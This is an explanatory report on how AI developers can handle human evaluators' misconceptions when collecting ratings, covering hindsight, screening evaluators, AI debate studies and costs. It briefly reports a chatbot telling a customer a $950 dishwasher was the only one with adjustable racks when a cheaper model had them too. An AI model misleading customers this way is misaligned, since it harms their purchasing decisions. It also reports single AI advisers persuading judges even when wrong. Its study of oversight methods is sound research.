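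Hindsight can fail if it reveals only part of the outcome. One chatbot told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. A customer who learned only that the $950 model had adjustable racks would have had no reason to complain.

With many medical misconceptions, the outcome is misleading. Most colds clear up within a week or two, so an evaluator who saw a patient recover after taking antibiotics might become more convinced that antibiotics work against colds. Parents often notice the first signs of autism at about the age when children receive the MMR vaccine, so a single case history could seem to confirm the myth that the vaccine causes autism. The evaluator would need to read clinical evidence that compares many treated and untreated people. A simulator that had learned a myth from human text might also generate a false outcome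 that supports it.

### Choosing other evaluators

A developer could also give the work to people who don't hold the misconception, but would need a valid test to find them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 candidates for a study of COVID-19 claims and kept 68, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. Before getting any help, the mainstream group judged about 64% of the claims correctly and the sceptics about 61%. Hiring only people with mainstream views would therefore have improved accuracy very little.

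The claims were too specific to judge from general views. Someone who believes that masks work may still not know whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Screening should test for the specific belief that determines the rating, as the four pairs of answers about colds do.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates think antibiotics cure colds, and 80% of them fail a screening test, along with 5% of everyone else. Then 60 believers and 665 others pass, which cuts the share of believers from 30% to about 8%. Screening works well for one misconception. But if 30% of people held each of ten unrelated misconceptions, a developer who accepted only people with none of them would keep about 3% of candidates (0.7 to the power of 10). It would be better to keep evaluators who fail a test and send them questions on other subjects.

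Hiring experts reduces the problem but may not remove it, since even physicists made more errors on physics statements that contradicted intuition, and practising teachers believed myths about education. A doctor is much less likely than a layperson to think that antibiotics cure colds, but the same short test would take the doctor only a few minutes. The test should cover only facts, because experts, such as the psychiatrists who rated mental health advice, can also disagree on principle.

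### Providing arguments at the moment of judgement

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether AI debate could help people with existing beliefs. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued opposite sides of a claim over three rounds and cited sources. The human judge could question them. In other sessions, a single AI adviser argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

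| Judges | Accuracy with debate (before → after) | Accuracy with one adviser (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate helped both groups equally, but it corrected confident errors less often. Judges who began wrong and highly confident switched to the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 62% for those who began wrong with low confidence, although few judges began so unsure.

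The single adviser was persuasive whether right or wrong. When it was right, it persuaded 75% of the judges who had been wrong. When it was wrong, only 49% of the judges who had been right kept their answer. When it agreed with judges who were wrong, 81% of them stayed wrong. This last case is the most worrying for misconceptions, because an AI model may have learned the same myth as the evaluator.

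Overall, judges ended up 84% accurate with a correct adviser and 37% accurate with an incorrect one. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, that adviser would have to be right about 70% of the time to match the debates. Many current models probably exceed that on well-studied medical questions, so a direct answer with sources might help more than a debate. Debate is more attractive when the developer can't tell whether the adviser can be trusted.

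A newer experiment gives weaker support for debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser produced no gain. But the debate group started below 50%, and random guesses on a second try would be right half the time on average. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from guessing again, and the experiment had no group that judged the claims twice without help to show how much.

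Other participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 67%, so the experiment doesn't establish that debate corrects the underlying belief. If the benefit of a debate doesn't carry over to other questions, evaluators would need help with every judgement.

Combining the judges' votes after the debates, giving more weight to confident judges, raised group accuracy from 46% to 65%. Group discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy further. AI judges had mixed results. When the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold false beliefs, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debates. Replacing people with AI judges may therefore leave a misconception in place or make its effects worse.

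### Where to spend the money

| Response | What the developer must have | When it may be worth more than further training |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for the belief | A good estimate of what evaluators believe | The ratings already exist and would be expensive to collect again |
| Wait for consequences | Outcomes that are visible soon, or a good simulator | Evaluators misjudge what an answer will lead to |
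| Choose other evaluators | A valid test of the belief | Only a minority hold the misconception |
| Provide evidence or a debate | Reliable sources or capable AI debaters | Nobody knows in advance which misconceptions will matter |

Suppose 100 evaluators will each judge 20 pairs of answers about colds, and 30 of them think antibiotics help. A half-hour course for those 30, with two ten-minute refreshers, would take 25 hours in total. Judging sessions in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes each. At that rate, debates on the 600 pairs assigned to the believers would take 110 hours, and debates on all 2,000 pairs would take 367. Giving the 600 pairs to the other 70 evaluators instead would add only about nine pairs per person.

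On this project, reassigning the pairs is the best use of money. If 80 of the 100 evaluators held the belief, each of the other 20 would have to judge 100 pairs instead of 20, and the course would make more sense. Debates would be too expensive for routine use, but a developer could reserve them for pairs on which trained evaluators disagree or feel unsure. Evaluators' confidence can also help a developer decide which judgements need an expert. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, judgements made after debates were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

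These hours don't measure how well the methods work. Dandekar and colleagues, who used short videos to change people's beliefs about a car, have not yet trained a full system on the resulting ratings, which would require many more ratings. Until someone trains full systems to compare several methods on the same task, a developer could compare them on a small scale by adding a group for each alternative to the trial of the antibiotics course.
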